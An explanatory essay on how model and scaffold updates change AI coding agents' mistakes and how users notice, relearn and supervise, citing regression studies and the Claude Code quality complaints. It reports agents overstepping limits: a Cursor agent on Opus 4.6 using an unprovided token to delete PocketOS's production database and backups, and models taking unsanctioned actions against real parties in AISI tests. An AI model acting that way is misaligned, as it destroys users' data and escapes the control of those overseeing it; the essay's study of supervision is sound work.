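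Their argument fits the coding results best. The researchers gave GPT-4 50 easy programming problems and asked for code only. In March, 52% of its answers ran and passed the tests exactly as written, but in June only 10% did, because the June version had started to put formatting marks around its code. When the researchers removed everything that wasn't code, the June version passed 70% of the problems and the March version still passed 52%. GPT-4 had become better at programming, so a person who copied out the code by hand would have gotten more working programs after the update, but software that ran the answers automatically would have broken.

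### New errors in later updates

Echterhoff and colleagues found new errors in every update they examined. The table gives five of them, including results on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The last column is the share of the old version's correct answers that the new version got wrong, calculated from the others. (Vicuna is a chat model built on Llama, and Phi is a family of small models from Microsoft.)

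| Update | Test | Old version right | New version right | New errors, share of all questions | Old correct answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 to 2 | HellaSwag | 72.7% | 72.9% | 10.3% | 14% |
| Phi 1.5 to 2 | HellaSwag | 69.8% | 78.0% | 3.1% | 4% |
| Llama 1 to 2 | GSM8K | 24.5% | 33.1% | 8.5% | 35% |
| Vicuna 1.3 to 1.5 | GSM8K | 26.7% | 29.9% | 11.6% | 43% |
| Phi 1.5 to 2 | GSM8K | 30.0% | 48.2% | 5.9% | 20% |

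Updates with larger accuracy gains tended to introduce fewer new errors. Some of the new errors would probably have appeared even if the developers had only retrained the old version, as in Srivastava and colleagues' experiment. The models are also old and fairly weak.

*No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) studied somewhat newer models, again small and open. All five main updates raised average accuracy, by 4 to 20 percentage points. But on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, each update produced 10 to 17 new errors among the 43 to 125 problems that the old version had solved. Each new version therefore failed at least 8% of the problems its predecessor had solved (10 of 125). In one of these problems, *n* cars drive towards *n* others, and the program has to count the collisions. The old Qwen model correctly multiplied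 *n* by *n*. The new one used a more sophisticated formula, which counts the pairs within one group, and got the wrong answer.

Sheng and Lu also checked whether new errors tend to occur where the old model had low confidence. If they did, a user who had always been careful with the old model's less confident answers would be partly protected. They measured the chance that a randomly chosen new error had lower confidence under the old model than a randomly chosen answer that stayed right, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Across the five updates, this ranged from 0.74 to 0.84 on a multiple-choice test of general knowledge and reasoning, but only from 0.44 to 0.64 on HumanEval. On code, then, the old model's confidence was little or no help in predicting where the next version would fail. The HumanEval figures are rough because there were so few new errors per update, and they come from one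 answer per problem. Confidence here is also computed from the model's internal probabilities, which users don't normally see.

The most recent comparison covers commercial models still on sale in 2026. In *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026) had successive versions of Gemini, GPT, Qwen and Llama grade passages from 0 to 3 for relevance to a search query, and compared the grades with those of human assessors. The models only graded passages and took no actions. With the same simple prompt throughout, new errors ranged from 2.3% of grades when Gemini 3.8 Flash replaced 3.7 Flash to 28.0% when GPT-5 mini replaced GPT-4o mini.

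The second figure, 28.0%, fits the paper's accuracy results only if it is a share of all passages, though Yu and colleagues describe it as the share of GPT-4o mini's correct grades that were lost. GPT-4o mini graded 56% to 60% of passages correctly, and GPT-5 mini 36% to 39%. Losing 28% of the correct grades would have left GPT-5 mini above 40%. If the figure is a share of all passages, GPT-5 mini got wrong nearly half of the passages that GPT-4o mini had graded correctly, rather than 28% of them.

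The Llama and Gemini updates both left average accuracy nearly unchanged, but the Llama update brought more than four times as many new errors, probably because it changed the model more. Llama 2 was a new generation that Meta had trained on more data, while Yu and colleagues think the Gemini releases, which came out within a few months of each other, were refinements of one underlying model. The programmer can't rely on version numbers to work out which kind of update she has received, though a jump of a whole generation is some reason for more caution.

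It is unclear how much chance contributed to these figures. Yu and colleagues ran each Gemini Flash version three times, found that its average accuracy varied by less than 0.1 percentage points, and concluded that the differences between versions were real. But individual grades can change from run to run while the average stays steady, just as the researchers say they can after an update. Chance could explain a good part of the 2.3% figure, though it can't plausibly explain the 28.0%.

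Yu and colleagues also asked what kinds of mistake were new. They had Gemini 3.8 Flash compare the reasoning of older and newer Gemini versions wherever the newer one had lost a correct grade. With the simple prompt, 31% of the new errors came from giving too much weight to a single keyword or side topic, and 14% from applying the criteria too strictly. A person could learn patterns like these, so a new version's mistakes may be no harder to learn than the old one's. (A model did this sorting, and the researchers checked 50 cases by hand.)

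### What shared errors say about successive versions

Two studies of how much different models' mistakes overlap seem to suggest that some mistakes persist when the model changes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, pairs did so 60% of the time on average, where random choice among the wrong answers would give 33%. Among 349 models on another, the figures were 42% and 13%. More accurate models shared wrong answers more often, and so did models from the same company or with the same architecture. Two closely related Llama models gave the same wrong answer 97% of the time.

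Successive versions of a model usually come from the same company and often share much of their design, so they probably agree at least as often as the typical pair of models. That would help users. Echterhoff and colleagues argue that people develop ways of coping with a model's familiar wrong answers, and that these stop working when a new version is wrong in a different way. If the programmer's agent always spoils a database change by dropping a column, she knows to check for missing columns.

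But Kim and colleagues' measure covers only the questions that both versions get wrong, which are in the bottom right cell of the two-by-two table. Even if Llama 1 and Llama 2 had given identical wrong answers to all of those questions (16.82% of the total), Llama 2 would still have made new errors on another 10.27%.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, use a measure that takes in the whole table. It builds on an older one called error consistency:

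$$k=\frac{c_{\text{obs}}-c_{\text{exp}}}{1-c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Here *c*<sub>obs</sub> is the share of questions on which the two models are both right or both wrong, and *c*<sub>exp</sub> is the share expected if their mistakes were unrelated. Two models each right 90% of the time would match on 82% of questions by chance (0.9² + 0.1²), so the formula counts only agreement beyond that. A *k* of 0 means chance agreement, and 1 means the models always succeed and fail together.

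Goel and colleagues' own measure, CAPA, adds two refinements. It counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement, and it uses the probability each model gives each option. If one model puts 80% on A and 20% on B, and the other puts 60% on A and 40% on B, their agreement on that question is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4, or 0.56. By this measure, as models become more capable, their mistakes become more similar.

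The models in both studies were mostly different products, and the questions were multiple-choice. But the older formula can also be applied to an update. For Llama 1 and Llama 2 on HellaSwag, *k* is about 0.48. New errors made up 10.27% of the questions, about half the 19.7% expected if the two versions' mistakes had been unrelated. The old version's mistakes therefore helped predict the new version's, but rather incompletely.

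The same formula shows how much similarity a user would need. If two versions are equally accurate and each is right on a share *p* of cases, the share of the new version's mistakes that are new errors is

$$(1-k)\,p$$

With *p* at 0.95 and *k* at 0.48, about half of the new version's mistakes would be in cases the old one handled correctly. For that share to fall to one in ten, *k* would have to be about 0.9. Goel and colleagues' trend suggests that successive versions of today's models may well be more alike than Llama 1 and 2 were, but even with a correlation that is high by the usual standards, the new version can still make many mistakes where the old one made none.

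### Mistakes that stay within one kind of work

The rates of new errors above are based on individual cases, but a user's mental model is mostly about kinds of work. Suppose the old agent got ten of 60 database changes wrong, and the new agent gets ten others wrong. Every one of those mistakes is a new error, but the programmer is still right that about one database change in six goes wrong, and checking every change still catches the mistakes. The rates therefore probably overstate how much an update harms someone with broad, simple beliefs, though they may be about right for someone with detailed ones.

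A task-by-task comparison of two versions of the same modern agent, with repeated runs and results split by kind of work, would settle much of this, but such comparisons are hard to find. There is some evidence that broad kinds of mistake recur across coding agents. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) reports on ten models that worked through chains of requests, each adding to the same program. For every model, the most common first failure was to carry out the request but break something that had worked before, which accounted for 37% to 55% of first failures, depending on the model. In 1,111 of 1,251 cases, the agent broke a feature it had built earlier in the chain.

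The deleted billing column is a mistake of this kind. If the programmer learned from it to test old features after each new request, that habit would have been useful with any of the ten models, though it wouldn't have told her which feature to test first. The evidence is also limited because the category is very broad, other AI models assigned the labels, and the ten models weren't successive versions of one agent.

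Model developers' advice on switching to a new model is evidence that agents change. Anthropic's advice to re-tune prompts for Opus 4.7, for example, implied changes large enough to disrupt users' routines. Such advice describes what an agent now tends to do, but it seldom identifies tasks the agent used to complete and no longer does.

An average score is occasionally enough to show whether a new model makes new mistakes. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a test in which GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, went beyond its authorised target in 48% of cases, and GPT-6 Astra in none. Since Astra never failed, it made no new errors on this test. But this was OpenAI's own test of one behaviour, so it doesn't show whether Astra's mistakes changed elsewhere.

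### One model in two scaffolds

An agent's results can change just as much when only its scaffold changes. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar turn-based games whose rules and goals an agent has to work out by playing. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, gives the model's scores in two scaffolds, called harnesses. In the Standard harness, Astra could carry forward only the notes it had written. In the Provider Adapter harness, it also kept its earlier reasoning between requests, and the software condensed long conversations to fit the model's context window. Astra's best score was 62.7% in the Standard harness and 99.9% in the Provider Adapter harness.

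Those two scores come from different effort settings, but that makes little difference to the comparison:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |

Reasoning effort had a large effect in the Standard harness and almost none in the other. Changing the default effort level, as Anthropic did with Opus 4.7, could therefore greatly change one user's agent and barely affect another's, even if both ran the same model in different harnesses.

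OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a similar result with GPT-5.6 Sol. With one setting that keeps earlier reasoning and another that condenses long conversations, Sol completed all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the public leaderboard had got past the first. OpenAI was reporting on its own model, but ARC Prize's results with Astra make the claim easy to believe.

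These figures show that the agents' performance changed, but not whether the remaining mistakes were of a different kind. They also can't go into a two-by-two table, because the ARC-AGI-3 score depends partly on how many actions an agent needs. The programmer could learn from them that an agent may become much more or less reliable overnight, but not whether to move her checks from databases to tests.

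The number and kind of new errors after an update depended on the instructions around the model as well as on the model. Yu and colleagues repeated their comparison with a more elaborate prompt, in which the model rated how well a passage answered a list of questions, and these ratings determined the grade. The update from GPT-4o mini to GPT-5 mini produced new errors on 11.5% of passages, down from 28.0% with the simple prompt, while the update from Gemini 2.5 Flash to 3.5 Flash produced them on 11.5%, up from 4.8%. In 18% of the Gemini update's new errors under the elaborate prompt, the new model reasoned soundly but gave a grade that contradicted its reasoning, compared with under 1% under the simple prompt.

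The other result comes from a real but primitive agent that Chen and colleagues tested. It answered questions by searching Wikipedia, using a standard scaffold called LangChain. With GPT-4's March version, it gave exactly the right answer 1.2% of the time, and with the June version 37.8%. The scaffold was the same in both tests and required the model's replies to be in a fixed format, which the March version often didn't follow. In one case, GPT-4 correctly found that two politicians were both Democrats, but the scaffold couldn't read the reply and returned an error message.

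A user of that agent in March would have concluded that it was hopeless at answering questions, but much of the trouble came from a poor fit between the model and the scaffold. The programmer's agent may be bad at databases for a similar reason. If its scaffold drops the description of the database from long conversations, fixing the scaffold could end those mistakes, while changing only the model might not.

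## Whether users notice a change and how fast they relearn

An update changes how the programmer supervises the agent in four steps. The agent's behaviour changes, she notices, she revises her belief about where it makes mistakes, and she changes what she checks. If the behaviour changes but a later step fails, she keeps her old habits. Suppose a new version starts writing bad tests. She may never see one because she doesn't read them, or she may see one and put it down to bad luck. She may also decide that the tests have got worse but still accept them, because she is busy and her permission rule lets the agent run tests without asking.

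The best-documented case of users noticing a change in a real agent is the wave of complaints about Claude Code in early 2026. The evidence on users' beliefs and supervision comes mostly from experiments with simpler AI systems.

### The complaints about Claude Code

VibeCodeHQ's *An AMD Director Documented Claude Code's Quality Collapse* reports that Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chipmaker AMD, posted a complaint on GitHub on 2 April 2026. Laurenzo wrote that changes since February had made Claude "unusable for complex engineering tasks". She said it had stopped reading widely before editing, made more mistakes and needed more intervention. Every senior engineer on her team had similar experiences, she added, according to TechRadar's *'Claude cannot be trusted to perform complex engineering tasks'*.

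She suspected a change that hid Claude's reasoning from users. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, replied that this change didn't reduce the reasoning itself. He pointed to two other changes, described in *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026). Since early February, Opus 4.6 had used adaptive thinking, which lets the model adjust how much it reasons about each task. In early March, Anthropic had also lowered the default effort level to medium.

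On 23 April, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes, all in the scaffold. The first was the lower default effort. The second was a bug affecting sessions that had been idle for more than an hour. Claude Code was supposed to clear old reasoning once, when the user came back, but it kept clearing reasoning on every later turn, so the agent lost its record of why it had done things. The third was an instruction to keep final responses to 100 words unless the task needed more, and text between tool calls to 25 words.

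| Change | Made | Reported by users | Acknowledged by Anthropic | Undone | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March | Soon afterwards | At release, in a notice in the app | 7 April | Confirmed |
| Bug that kept discarding earlier reasoning | 26 March | As forgetfulness and repetition, date unclear | 23 April | 10 April | Confirmed |
| Instruction to keep replies short | 16 April | Only within general complaints | 23 April | 20 April | Confirmed |
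| Reasoning hidden from view | 5–12 March | 2 April | By 14 April, as a change to the display only | – | Suspected, denied by Anthropic |
| Adaptive thinking | Early February | 2 April, as a decline since February | By 14 April | – | Suspected, not among Anthropic's causes |

Willison (2026) noted that the complaints came from real problems but that the models themselves had not caused them. A user who thought "Opus 4.6 has got worse" had therefore noticed a real problem but wrongly attributed it to the model.

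The overlap between the changes made such mistakes likely. The instruction to keep replies short came out on the same day as Opus 4.7 and lasted four days, so anyone who formed an impression of the new model in that time was partly judging the instruction. The bug affected only people who returned to a session after more than an hour away. If the programmer took a long lunch and her colleague worked through his, she could have found the agent forgetful while he noticed no change, and both would have been right about their own sessions. She might have learned to start a new session after lunch, a rule that would have worked for only 15 days.

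It is debatable whether the lower effort setting was a silent update. Anthropic explained it in the app and listed it in the changelog, but many users complained that the company hadn't highlighted it. The reversal was also hard to follow. On 14 April, a week after Anthropic says it restored the higher default, Nolan still reported that the company would test a return to high effort with business customers.

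### What one developer's logs add

*Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (benvanik, 2026), the analysis behind Laurenzo's post, covers 6,852 session files and 234,760 tool calls between 30 January and 1 April. Claude wrote it using the logs of one expert developer, Ben Vanik, who programs graphics chips and other low-level systems.

| | 30 Jan – 12 Feb | 13 Feb – 7 Mar | 8 – 23 Mar | 24 Mar – 1 Apr |
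|---|---|---|---|---|
| Files read per edit | 6.6 | 2.8 | 2.0 | 2.0, then 1.6 (weekly figures) |
| Edits to files the agent hadn't recently read | 6.2% | 24.2% | 33.7% | not given |
| User interruptions per 1,000 tool calls | 0.9 | 1.9 | 5.9 | 11.4 |

The middle row closely matches the programmer's own warning sign, an agent that edits before opening the relevant file. An experienced user could see this change in the log before the mistakes surfaced.

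The dates don't fit Anthropic's account well. Files read per edit fell from 6.3 in the first week of February to 1.6 in the last week of the data, and about two-thirds of that fall came before 4 March, when Anthropic made the first of its three confirmed changes. The instruction to keep replies short came two weeks after the data ended, so it can't explain any of the decline Laurenzo reported. InfoQ (2026) found that the symptoms she described align closely with Anthropic's explanation, although the explanation doesn't verify every claim. The symptoms may fit, but something else must have caused the decline before 4 March.

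The cause Laurenzo suspected doesn't fit either. Vanik's logs allow an estimate of how long Claude's reasoning was even where the text is hidden. The typical length had already dropped from about 2,200 characters to 720 by late February. It was about 560 just before Anthropic began hiding the reasoning and about 600 once all of it was hidden, which supports Cherny's reply. Adaptive thinking, which is meant to let the model reason less when less is enough, arrived at about the right time. But it is only a plausible cause, because Vanik's work was changing too. In February he ran one to three sessions at a time on two parts of one project. By early March he was running five to ten or more, spread over ten projects.

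Some of the numbers are also shakier than they look. The table's first column rests on few cases, because the report's percentages imply only about 1,200 edits and 15 interruptions in those two weeks. Chance couldn't produce a twelvefold rise from that, but the exact multiple means little. Vanik also wrote a script to catch phrases such as "should I continue?" and force the agent to carry on. The report counts 173 catches after 8 March and none before, and treats the contrast as a measure of decline. But Vanik added each phrase after a particular incident, so if the script wasn't running earlier, the zero is empty. (The categories of catches add up to 149, not 173.)

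### How long noticing took

Vanik's report dates the first complaint about quality to 8 March, four days after Anthropic lowered the default effort. If that change was the cause, someone noticed within four days. But if the agent had been getting worse since mid-February, as seems likely from the logs, noticing took about three weeks. During those weeks Vanik gave the agent more freedom. He was "emboldened by February's success", according to his report, when he scaled up in early March, but the agent was already reading less than half as many files per edit as before.

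His growing trust in the agent may have been justified. The report calls February's work "proven and productive" in one place but says in another that the decline began that month. If the work was still good, the agent had changed its habits without yet making more mistakes, so he had nothing to notice. If it was already worse, he is a clear example of an expert whose trust grew while the agent declined.

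LeadDev's *How Anthropic’s silence fueled a Claude Code trust crisis* (2026) describes seven weeks in which other users noticed a problem but assumed it was their own. Some people told Fortune (2026) that they felt "gaslit" by the company's response, and several power users said they had cancelled their subscriptions. A user who blames her prompts has in a sense noticed the change, but she will rewrite them when she should be reading more of the agent's work.

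Anthropic also had trouble identifying the problems. It began looking into reports in early March but at first found them hard to distinguish from the normal variation in user feedback. Its tests didn't reproduce the problems, and InfoQ reports that its staff were using different builds from the public one. The bug got past human and automated code review and several kinds of tests. Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause, and the programmer would have only her own sessions to work from.

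The instruction to keep replies short shows how hard it can be to notice a change. Anthropic found no harm from it in several weeks of testing, and only a broader set of tests later revealed a 3% drop on one of them. If that meant a fall from 80% of jobs done correctly to 77%, a user who judged by results alone would need to see about 2,900 jobs with each version to have an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual significance level. At five jobs a day, that would take more than a year and a half with each version. Even if the agent's failure rate on database changes doubled from one in six to one in three, the programmer would need to see about 100 changes with each version. She makes two a week, so that would take about a year per version.

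So users who notice a change within days are probably reacting to the agent's manner or to a few striking failures. This can be a very effective way to notice a change, because an agent that edits files it hasn't read, or keeps asking whether to go on, looks different at once. But changes in manner are only loosely related to changes in mistakes. A user who had learned to worry about agents editing files they hadn't read could mistake Opus 4.7's less frequent tool use for a decline.

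The Claude Code case was also relatively easy to notice because quality seems to have fallen broadly enough to irritate people who used the agent all day. Bansal and colleagues worried about updates that improve the AI overall but introduce a few new errors where users have stopped looking. Users would see no general decline after such an update, and those who were pleased with the new version might well read less of its work.

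### Judging whether an update helped

Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025), in *Assessing Policy Updates*, tested whether people can tell when an update has made an agent worse. Their 280 participants watched a simple agent collect coloured balls and avoid lava on a grid, and corrected any moves they disagreed with. The software then offered to replace the agent with whichever of several ready-made versions best matched the corrections. The researchers had told participants that updates can make an agent worse.

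One group compared the old and new versions on the board where they had just given their corrections. When an update had failed to improve the agent's average score across 18 different boards, this group kept the old version only 42% of the time. (A group that saw a board chosen to bring out the difference did so 73% of the time.)

Solomon and colleagues attribute this to a tendency to assume that feedback always helps. But the new version had been selected to fit the corrections, so it may well have done better on the board these participants were watching. Their mistake would then have been to generalise from one good performance. The programmer would make the same mistake if a new model handled her billing tables perfectly on the first day and she concluded that it was better at everything. Accepting updates by default was also a reasonable policy in the experiment, since 65% of updates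 improved the agent's average score among participants who got every update automatically.

Solomon and colleagues also say that users often keep trusting an AI after an update has made it worse, but the citation they give for this is doubtful. They cite a 2020 paper called *Effect of model updates on user trust in AI systems* and list Zhang, Liao and Bellamy as its first three authors. Those three did publish a paper on trust in AI that year, but it was called *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, and it tested whether showing an AI's confidence helps people trust it appropriately. Solomon and colleagues may have confused the two. Their claim could still be true, and their own experiment gives it some support, but the citation is not further evidence for it.

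### Reports of decline when nothing has changed

Users can also make the opposite error and see a decline in an agent that hasn't changed. Chance alone would lead many users to report one. Suppose 10,000 programmers each use an agent that gets one in six database changes wrong, and each has it make four changes in the two weeks after a release. Even if the release had no effect on the agents, about 1,300 programmers would see at least two of their four changes fail. The release would seem an obvious explanation to many of them, and the programmers whose changes all went well would have no reason to post anything.

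Vanik's logs contain a likely example. Some users believed that Claude reasoned less during American business hours, when demand was high. His report found the reverse. After Anthropic began hiding the reasoning, its estimated length was about 18% lower outside business hours than during them. The report still concluded that Claude's reasoning now varied with load, because the ratio between the best and worst hours had risen from 2.6 to 8.8. But the best hour in the second ratio, 1 a.m., had only 13 samples. Without the two hours that had 50 samples or fewer, the ratio is still 2.6.

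Load may still have had an effect. An Anthropic spokesperson has said the company doesn't degrade its models to serve demand better, and outsiders can't easily check that. But the evidence for the belief disappears once the tiny samples are removed, and the report presented a result that went against the belief as subtler support for it.

There seems to be no published estimate of how often users report a decline that didn't happen. Anthropic's remark about normal variation in feedback implies that some complaints arrive whatever the company does, but it gives no number. When people in Solomon and colleagues' experiment compared two versions of the agent on the board they had just corrected, they rejected about 10% of the updates that improved it. This is the nearest measurement, but they watched both versions side by side, which users of a coding agent rarely do. The dispute over GPT-4 and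 prime numbers suggests that users can also be right that an AI's behaviour changed but wrong that it became less capable.

False alarms do less harm than missed declines, but they still do some. If the programmer suspects a decline after every release and is usually wrong, she may start to dismiss her suspicions, even when a decline is real.

### When feedback fails to change a belief

A user who has seen the new version fail still has to revise her beliefs about it. In *The Belief Update Gate*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) reanalyzed their experiment with the scripted AI assistant, in which people on average adjusted their estimates of its accuracy by only about half as much as they should have. The reanalysis shows that this average combines two very different kinds of response.

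Participants didn't change their estimate after 67.3% of the 7,200 rounds. When they did change it, they moved it about 95% as far as they should have. They were more likely to change it when the AI's result was further from what they expected, which is why the overall adjustment was as high as half of what it should have been even though only a third of the estimates moved. The shortfall came mostly from estimates that didn't change, not from adjustments that were too small.

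Some people never changed an estimate in all 30 rounds. The results they saw were at least as surprising as everyone else's, and their estimates were off by an average of about 30 percentage points at both the start and the end of a task. Everyone else began with slightly larger errors and cut them to 21 points. Being familiar with AI, enjoying hard thinking or being inclined to trust automation didn't reliably predict who would never change an estimate during a task.

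People who left the slider where it was may still have changed their minds. Someone who moves from 70% to 68% may not bother to adjust it, and answering the same question after every round is tedious. Biswas and colleagues stress that their data can't separate these possibilities from real inertia. The 95% figure is descriptive and covers only the rounds in which people moved, so it doesn't mean that they learned almost perfectly in those rounds. Nobody in this experiment had to recover from an update.

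Two results may still matter for the programmer. Participants were less likely to change an estimate when it was already high, and they changed their estimates most often in the first three rounds of a task. Someone who has trusted an agent's tests for half a year has a high estimate and is long past her first rounds. If the results apply to her, she will often keep the same estimate after a single bad test.

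### Why long experience can slow relearning

Even a perfectly rational user would relearn slowly if she didn't know that an update had happened. Suppose a more careful colleague of the programmer reads every test. He has read *N* tests from the old version and found 98% of them good. Without his knowledge, an update lowers the true figure to 80%. If he treats all the tests as coming from the same agent, then after reading *k* tests from the new version his estimate will be, on average,

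$$\frac{0.98N+0.8k}{N+k}$$

For this to fall to 90%, *k* has to reach 0.8*N*. If he had read 800 tests before the update, he needs to read another 640, which takes 32 working days at twenty a day. That is about six weeks, as long as Opus 4.7 lasted before its successor. If he knows about the update and gives his old experience only as much weight as ten tests, he needs eight more, which takes less than half a day.

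His experience slows him down only because he doesn't know it is out of date. If he knew, he would adjust as fast as a newcomer with ten tests behind her. Real people don't average everything they have seen, and he might well become suspicious after three bad tests in one morning. But the example shows why it is more useful to notice that something has changed than to notice any particular mistake. It also shows the risk of giving old experience too little weight. If the update hadn't affected the tests, he would have thrown away 800 useful observations.

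The programmer is worse off than her colleague because she accepts tests without reading them, so *k* stays at zero until one causes trouble elsewhere. In contrast, the workers in Bansal and colleagues' game, who did relearn, got immediate feedback.

### When a changed belief doesn't change supervision

Vanik completed every step. Once he had decided that the agent was worse, he interrupted it far more often, wrote a script to stop it from giving up early, and went from running many sessions at once back to watching a single one. He blamed the wrong change, but that probably didn't matter much, because supervising an agent well requires knowing what it now gets wrong, but often not why. The cause matters more for fixing the problem. A user who blamed the model itself might have cancelled a subscription when changing one setting would have helped.

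One expert's rate of interrupting the agent rose twelvefold over two months, and he said this was because the agent needed more correcting. Anthropic suggests that experienced users interrupt more because they have better instincts, but part of a rise can also come from changes in the agent, or from harder and less familiar work, even when the user's skill stays the same.

Other users didn't change their settings, or couldn't. After people complained that Claude Code seemed less intelligent, Anthropic added notices at startup and a control for choosing the effort level. Most users stayed on medium effort. Some may not have read the notices, and others may have read them, agreed that the agent was worse and never got round to changing the setting. But many may have chosen sensibly, because Anthropic's tests had found that medium effort was only slightly less capable and much faster on most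 tasks. We can't tell from this how many users had each reason. According to Nolan, users on the Pro plan of Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, couldn't change the default.

A higher setting didn't always help either. Dimitris Papailiopoulos, a research manager at Microsoft, complained that he had set effort to the maximum and the agent was still sloppy and repeated its mistakes. The lower default can't have caused that, but the bug that discarded earlier reasoning might have, and no effort setting would have fixed that bug.

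Wang and Yin's experiments also show a gap between what people think of an AI and what they do with it, since changed explanations could affect people's trust but not how often they took the AI's advice. According to Solomon and colleagues' summary, the changes also affected how accurate and consistent the AI seemed. Biswas and colleagues argue that researchers should distinguish this gap from a failure to update beliefs, because the two need different remedies. Showing the programmer more bad tests might convince her that the tests have become worse. But if she already believes that and her permission rule still lets them through, more evidence won't help until she changes the rule.

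## Whether experience can teach users about rare, damaging actions

The programmer can learn about her agent's ordinary database mistakes because she sees one about every three weeks. But she could work with agents for years without any of them wiping a whole database or using a password nobody gave it.

Being good at catching an agent's common mistakes may not prepare a user for rare, damaging ones. She gets no practice at catching them, and her first feedback may be the damage. Missing one also does far more harm, because a single deletion could lose her company months of data.

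### What a clean record can rule out

Suppose the agent has never done anything seriously damaging in her sessions. Let *p* be the share of sessions in which it would. The chance of *n* clean sessions in a row is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>, and the 95% upper bound on *p* is the value at which that chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Longrightarrow\quad p\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded. If the true rate were above this bound, she would have had more than a 95% chance of seeing at least one incident by now. The table is based on her having 20 sessions a week.

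| Clean sessions | Time needed | Upper bound on the rate |
|---|---|---|
| 170 | 60 days | 1.8%, or one session in 57 |
| 750 | 9 months | 0.4%, or one in 250 |
| 1,500 | 17 months | 0.2%, or one in 500 |

The true rate may be far below the bound, and she may have other reasons to think so, such as the maker's tests, but she can't establish it from her own clean record.

The formula also assumes that sessions are independent and that the rate is constant. If she spent all 750 sessions on the same internal tool, she learned less than she would have from 750 varied sessions, and she may have learned very little about the payments system.

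The assumption of a constant rate is the bigger problem. If a new model arrives about every 60 days, nine months of sessions would cover four or five models. To claim the 0.4% bound, she has to pool her sessions across all of them, which assumes the point in dispute, that updates don't change the rate of damaging actions. If she counts only sessions with the current model, she has about 170 just before its successor arrives, and her bound is more than four times as high. The older sessions are some evidence, because successive versions tend to share some of their mistakes, but she doesn't know how much to discount them.

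Whether 1.8% or 0.4% is low enough depends on the damage. Suppose each session saves her an hour, and her company would lose 500 hours if the agent wiped a database. Letting the agent run unwatched then breaks even at one wipe in 500 sessions. To rule out a higher rate, she would need 1,500 sessions without a wipe from an unchanged agent. That would take her 17 months, and no recent Opus model has lasted close to that long.

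### Nine seconds at PocketOS

On 24 April 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running Opus 4.6, deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company that makes booking management software for car rental firms. A production database is the live one that customers depend on. The agent deleted both the database and its backups with a single request that took nine seconds, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*.

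Jer Crane, the founder, published an account the next day. Information Age's *Gone in 9 seconds* quotes him as saying that the agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing. It ran into a problem with its login details and decided "entirely on its own initiative" to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted the data. Crane had written explicit safety rules into the project's configuration.

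The agent had found a token, a kind of password for programs, that PocketOS had created for routine work on its web domains. According to a copy of Crane's post on Readwise, the company would never have stored the token if it had known the token could also delete production data. Crane also didn't know that Railway kept the backups in the same volume as the data. The latest backup he could recover was three months old.

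In Railway's reply, Abdelwahab wrote that the request carried valid credentials, so the system had honoured it as it would any other. Railway later recovered all the data. Its dashboard had given people 48 hours to undo the same kind of deletion, but requests sent by programs took effect at once. Tom's Hardware reports that Railway has since extended the 48-hour window to requests from programs. The disruption lasted about 30 hours, according to *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026).

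Watching the agent would probably not have helped once it had sent the request. Interrupting an agent stops its next actions, but it can't recall an instruction that has already reached another company's servers. Nine seconds is also very little time to read a command and understand what it will do. This command contained the word "volumeDelete" but identified the volume only by a string of letters and digits, so a watcher would have needed to know which volume that was.

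There was a better chance to stop the agent a little earlier, when it went beyond its task and picked up a token it hadn't been given for the job. It couldn't delete anything without that token, so someone who saw this and understood what it meant could have intervened in time.

If the agent had asked for approval first, Crane would have had as long as he liked to think, but he still wouldn't have known what the token could do or where the backups were. He might have refused anyway, since he had never asked the agent to delete anything, or he might have taken the command for a harmless clean-up of the test system. Months of watching an agent write code wouldn't have taught him what he needed to know about the token or the backups, because both facts were about Railway.

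No one could have had long experience with this version either, because Opus 4.6 had been out for less than three months. Even a user who had run 20 sessions a week since its launch without seeing a damaging action could have ruled out only rates above about 1.3% of sessions.

Watching helps more when the damage builds gradually. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* describes an alleged case involving Claude Code. If the files disappeared at a steady rate, a user who stopped the agent after ten seconds would have lost fewer than 5,000. An experienced user who reacts quickly could limit such damage, but only if she were watching the screen.

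### Damaging behaviour that increases between versions

A clean record with one model is less useful to users because damaging behaviour is more common in some models than in others. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, ran one cyber security challenge 122 times with several models. In ten runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations on the internet. Those runs included 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The pooled rate of about 8% of runs is therefore too low for Mythos 5 and too high for the other models, unless Mythos 5 also had most of the runs.

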